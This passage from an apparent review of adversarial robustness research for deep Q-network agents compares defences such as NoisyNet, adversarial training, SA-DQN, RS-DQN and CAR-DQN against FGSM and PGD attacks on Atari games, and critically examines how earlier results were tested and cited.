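Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a misleading test. The 2018 experiment used one attack method at one limit, so its results can be checked for only one of these signs, blackbox attacks doing more damage than whitebox ones. Checking for the other four requires multi-step attacks, larger limits or a random search for harmful images. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes such checks as required for later research on random defences. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued that a test can be misleading without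 showing any of the five signs.

A multi-step attack would have been the most useful addition to the tests. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports that ordinary DQN agents "all perform terribly" against one such attack, PGD, at the same limit of 1/255. An advantage under FGSM might disappear under an attack that strong.

NoisyNet's training is also not specifically aimed at finding the amount of noise that would protect the network best. It adjusts the noise to reduce errors in estimating Q-values, and in ordinary training none of those errors come from an attacker. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) addressed robustness more directly by using adversarial examples to train the strength of a network's noise.

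### How the result spread

Surveys repeated the favourable result without much scrutiny. In their own survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) classed the December 2017 preprint as adversarial training and the June 2018 paper as "secure exploration". They reported NoisyNet's success but left the earlier comparison out of their summary of the preprint, so a reader would not learn that the two papers disagree.

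*Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by other researchers, reports that ε-greedy agents were more robust to training-time attacks and, in the next paragraph, that NoisyNet agents were more resilient to them, without commenting on the contradiction. Elsewhere it calls parameter noise "very effective" against whitebox and blackbox attacks in both training and testing. This overstates the evidence, because the 2018 training-time attack was blackbox only, and ε-greedy agents' scores fell less in the 2017 whitebox training-time comparison.

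No independent test of NoisyNet as a defence has been found. Research on robust DQN agents continues, but it uses other methods as baselines. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), for example, compares its new agent with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, two defences that change the network's loss function.

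## How the defences fared in tests by others

Behzadan and Hsu warned in 2019 that adversarial training makes an agent robust to the type of attack it trained on but leaves it vulnerable to others. That year they proposed a benchmark that does not depend on a particular attack method. It assumes that the attacker can make the agent take any action, and it measures the fewest forced actions needed to ruin an episode.

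As in their test of adversarially guided exploration, a second DQN agent learns to attack the target and loses 1 point for each intervention. At each step it observes the state and the action the target is about to take, then either does nothing or forces the action to which the target gives the lowest Q-value. When the episode ends, the attacker gets the difference between 500, the highest possible score, and the target's score. An attacker that ends an episode after nine steps with seven forced actions gets 491 − 7 = 484 points.

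Behzadan and Hsu measured how many actions an attacker needed to force per episode against three CartPole agents. The average was 6.95 for the DQN, 7.72 for PPO2 and 8.71 for A2C. (PPO2 and A2C learn a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value.) Behzadan and Hsu concluded that the DQN was the least resilient.

These differences are smaller than they look. The DQN lost 491.15 points, so its pole fell after about 9 steps, while A2C's fell after about 12. The attacker intervened on 74% to 81% of the steps against every agent, and it needed more forced actions against A2C mostly because the episodes were longer. A second test, which limited the attacker to five forced actions, showed much larger differences between the agents. The DQN lost 462.5 points, PPO2 268.2 and A2C 224.

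The DQN came last, and its settings list parameter-space noise as the exploration method. This result is not evidence against noise as a defence, because Behzadan and Hsu did not test a DQN without it. The three agents also used different algorithms and trained for different lengths of time, from 100,000 steps for the DQN to a million for PPO2. In addition, the noise was meant to make harmful perturbations harder to compute, which does not help against an attacker who can force any action.

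### The 2020 re-test

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of adversarial training. To represent Behzadan and Munir's method, they trained baseline DQN agents with 50% of frames under attack, then attacked every frame with ten-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 1/255. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, first without an attack and then under PGD. The ordinary agent's Road Runner scores come from a later test by Haoran Li and colleagues in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. SA-DQN is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

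| Game | Ordinary DQN | DQN trained with 50% of frames attacked | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10.1 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9.4 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

Adversarial training made the agents worse at all four games and gave them almost no protection. In Bank Heist, the adversarially trained agent scored lower under attack than the ordinary one. The perturbation limit was almost the same as in 2017, so larger perturbations can't explain the poor results.

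### What SA-DQN does differently

SA-DQN adds a penalty to the usual DQN training loss. Let a\* be the action with the highest Q-value on the clean image s. For each image in a training batch, the penalty is

max{ max [Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a\*)], −c }

where the inner maximum runs over all altered images s̃ within the perturbation limit and all actions a other than a\*, and c is a small positive constant. Suppose the best action is worth 0.80 on the clean image and the runner-up 0.60, but some altered image changes these values to 0.66 and 0.74. The runner-up is now ahead by 0.08, which is the penalty. Training reduces it until a\* stays ahead by at least c on every altered image.

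The worst altered image is hard to find. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which may miss it. The version in the table uses a convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on how far the Q-values can shift. The bound may be higher than the true shift, but it covers every possible attack within the limit, so it can also certify that no such attack would change a particular action. In Pong this was true of every action the agent took during the test games, and in Road Runner of 47.5% of them. Training takes longer, about 50 hours on one graphics card instead of 15.

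The more important difference from the 2017 method is probably where training uses the altered images. In Behzadan and Munir's experiments, the agent acted on altered images and computed its learning targets from them, so an attack could teach it false values. An SA-DQN agent acts on clean images, stores them and computes its targets from them, using altered images only in the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also support the penalty with a theorem, but it guarantees very little for a DQN. According to the theorem, the reward an attacker can take away is at most a constant times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities. A DQN always takes its top action, so this change is either 0 or 1. At γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, far more than any agent could lose. So the theorem is informative only if no perturbation changes any action, and then the agent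 obviously loses nothing.

Their analysis raises the question of whether robustness has to reduce performance. They describe a toy problem with three states in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while tossing a coin at every step has a value of 50 in both cases. Li and colleagues reply that such conflicts are rare in practice. A change of one grey level in Pong does not move the ball, so the best action stays the same, and an agent with accurate Q-values for the altered images would lose nothing. On this view, the weakness is an error in the network that better training could correct. SA-DQN's Pong result fits this view, but without an attack it scored somewhat lower than an ordinary DQN in Freeway and Bank Heist, so robustness still reduced performance in practice.

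### How fair was the re-test?

In 2017, Behzadan and Munir reported that agents trained under FGSM attacks did better against FGSM attacks, a narrower claim than the one Zhang and colleagues tested. Both papers could be right, because this training could help an agent a lot against FGSM and not at all against PGD.

The baseline also differs from the 2017 experiments. Its attack rate of 50% lies between the rates at which the 2017 agents recovered and those at which they did not. Its agents used a variant called double DQN with prioritised replay, which can sample attacked experiences more often than they occur. They also observed single frames instead of stacks of four.

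The timing of the attacks may matter most. In 2017 the attacks started when the agents were at or near their best. The 2020 paper gives no starting point for the attacks on the baseline. SA-DQN trained for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, and the perturbation limit then rose gradually over 4 million steps. If the baseline faced full-strength attacks from the first frame, the comparison put adversarial training at an unnecessary disadvantage.

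A 2019 experiment is more favourable to the original claim. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marc Fischer and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained DQN agents with and without a one-step attack on their observations. They then tested the agents against PGD with 1, 4 and 50 steps at a limit of 0.004. One-step PGD is the same as FGSM. Each cell shows average scores over 15 games, first for the agent trained without attacks and then for the agent trained under attack.

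| Game | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 → 23.07 | 0 → 22.53 | 0 → 21.20 |
| Bank Heist | 17.33 → 138.67 | 3.33 → 45.33 | 2.67 → 42.00 |
| Pong | −21 → −5.80 | −20.73 → −12.87 | −21 → −13.67 |
| Boxing | 7.40 → 10.60 | −2.80 → 9.20 | 3.80 → 8.87 |
| Road Runner | 0 → 1,313 | 0 → 1,267 | 0 → 1,247 |

Training under attack helped in every game against every version of the test attack. In Pong, the gain against the one-step attack was very close to the gain from −21 to −5 in the 2017 experiments. About half of that gain disappeared against stronger attacks, though in Freeway nearly all of it remained. Without a test attack, the Freeway score fell from 33.00 to 21.73, while the Pong score stayed at about 20.

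However, this test did not replicate the 2017 method, because its training attack worked in the opposite direction. Normal FGSM changes the pixels to make the agent's preferred action look worse. Fischer and colleagues reversed the sign, so the preferred action looked better. They wanted to create an illusion of success during training, so that the agent would play badly once the perturbation stopped. Training on these images made the agents more robust. Perhaps the preferred action looked better than it was, and the true rewards then taught the network to react less to small changes, but the paper does not test this. It also doesn't give the share of frames attacked, so the results don't show how much attack an agent tolerates.

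The experiment is also relevant to NoisyNet, because all of these DQN agents trained with it. Without adversarial training, such an agent still got the worst possible score in Pong under a one-step attack, at the same limit that Behzadan and Munir used. Fischer and colleagues turned the noise off when they played validation games to choose the best version of each agent, and probably also in the final tests. If so, training with NoisyNet does little to protect an agent once the noise is off. The experiment included no agent trained without NoisyNet for comparison, so it may still have helped slightly.

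Fischer and colleagues mainly proposed a different kind of adversarial training, RS-DQN, which splits the agent into two networks. The first learns Q-values in the standard way. The second, the "student", plays the game and learns to copy the first network's choices. Only the student trains on adversarial images, and for each one it is trained to pick the action that the first network prefers on the clean version.

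An RS-DQN agent whose training was not attacked scored 16.73 in Pong without a test attack and 16.80 under 50-step PGD. Its adversarial training images came from FGSM, a one-step attack, at the same limit of 0.004. Training on FGSM images can therefore protect an agent against a much stronger attack, at least one with the same limit. This counts against the simplest explanation for the 2017 method's poor results, that FGSM is too weak to train on. Like SA-DQN, RS-DQN keeps the altered images out of the Q-value targets, which again suggests that keeping them out is what matters.

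### Robust agents since 2020

Later methods mostly followed Zhang and colleagues in changing the training loss. RADIAL-DQN, for example, adds a loss based on certified bounds on the network's outputs.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, objected that keeping the agent's action unchanged is not enough. A robust agent should also avoid situations in which a single mistake would be disastrous. Their method, WocaR-DQN, trains an additional network to estimate the reward an agent would get under the worst possible attack. Its learning target is

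r + γ min Q̲(s′, a′)

where Q̲ is the worst-case estimate and the minimum runs over the actions that an attacker could trick the agent into taking in s′. Suppose three actions there have worst-case values of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10, and the attacker can bring about either of the first two. With no immediate reward, the target is 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. If the attacker could also bring about the third action, the target would drop to 0.099, and the agent would learn to stay away from s′.

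Liang and colleagues' WocaR-DQN also puts more weight on robustness in states where the choice of action matters most, by building the importance of a state into the loss. Behzadan and Hsu had the same aim with adversarially guided exploration, but their method did not make the agent explore more often in such states.

Ordinary DQN training minimises an average error, so a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong on the few unusual images an attacker looks for. CAR-DQN, from Li and colleagues, therefore gives the most weight to the largest errors in each batch. It measures each error as the gap between a target, again computed from clean images, and the network's estimate for the worst altered image.

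Li and colleagues' February 2025 comparison appears to be the most recent of these agents on Atari games. They trained the robust agents with a perturbation limit of 1/255 and tested them with ten-step PGD at that limit and at larger ones. They used released versions of SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN but had to replicate WocaR-DQN. The SA-DQN and CAR-DQN scores are for the versions that use convex relaxation.

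| Agent | Pong, 5/255 | Bank Heist, 5/255 | Road Runner, 1/255 | Road Runner, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −20.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | −19.6 | 1,030 | 44,960 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 1,093 | 45,990 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.6 | 1,094 | 45,636 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 21 | 1,191 | 49,456 | 15,592 |

With perturbations of 1/255, the limit in Behzadan and Munir's experiments, the best agents now lose almost none of their score to PGD attacks in any of the four games tested. Larger perturbations are still a problem. In Road Runner at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN kept about half of its normal score and CAR-DQN about a third.

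A good score against PGD can also be misleading. RADIAL-DQN won every point in Pong against PGD with a perturbation limit of 5/255, but scored only 4.9 on average against MinBest, another attack with the same limit. Behzadan and Hsu had warned about this kind of gap, which here appeared in an agent far more robust than any they tested.

Adversarial training has also done much better with a gentler schedule, at least in Pong. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), Junlin Wu and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik raised the perturbation limit in stages, trained several agents at each stage and started the next stage from the best of them. Agents trained this way withstood much larger perturbations in Pong, where Zhang and colleagues' baseline lost every point at a perturbation of 1/255.

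### Other kinds of change

All of these methods protect against small changes to individual pixels. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Ezgi Korkmaz (2023) tested agents against changes that do not depend on the network's weights, such as blurring or rotating the picture. Agents trained to be robust, including SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, remained vulnerable to these changes, and ordinary training could produce more robust policies than adversarial training. These findings are consistent with the PGD results, because a penalty for reacting to changes of one grey level does not directly limit how an agent reacts to a rotated screen. However, they show that a high score under PGD is poor evidence of general robustness, and that a defence against one kind of change can make an agent worse at handling another.

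In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested seven defences that require no retraining and instead process a finished agent's observations before it uses them. Their benchmark covers 192 combinations of attacks and defences for DQN and two other algorithms, in a lunar landing task and a driving task. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks, while averaging the last three observations worked consistently well. The benchmark includes neither of the defences that Behzadan studied, since the one defence that adds random noise applies it to the observations rather than the weights.

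Averaging may also have done well partly because of how it was tested. In Mohan and colleagues' software, the attack uses the agent's network but not the defence, which processes the observation afterwards. An attacker who knew about the averaging could choose perturbations that add up over three steps instead of cancelling out. Athalye and colleagues had raised a similar objection to tests of randomised defences.

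Adversarial training in roughly its 2017 form is still in use. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies it to a double DQN that controls the voltage in a power grid. As in Behzadan and Munir's experiments, the agent first trains without attacks, here for 1,000 episodes. FGSM or PGD attacks then alter its voltage readings, with a probability of 0.5 per episode. Attacking by episode could make a difference, because if an attack lasts for the whole episode, about half of the agent's new experiences are completely clean. Attacking each observation separately at the same rate would leave only a quarter of them clean, since each experience contains two observations.
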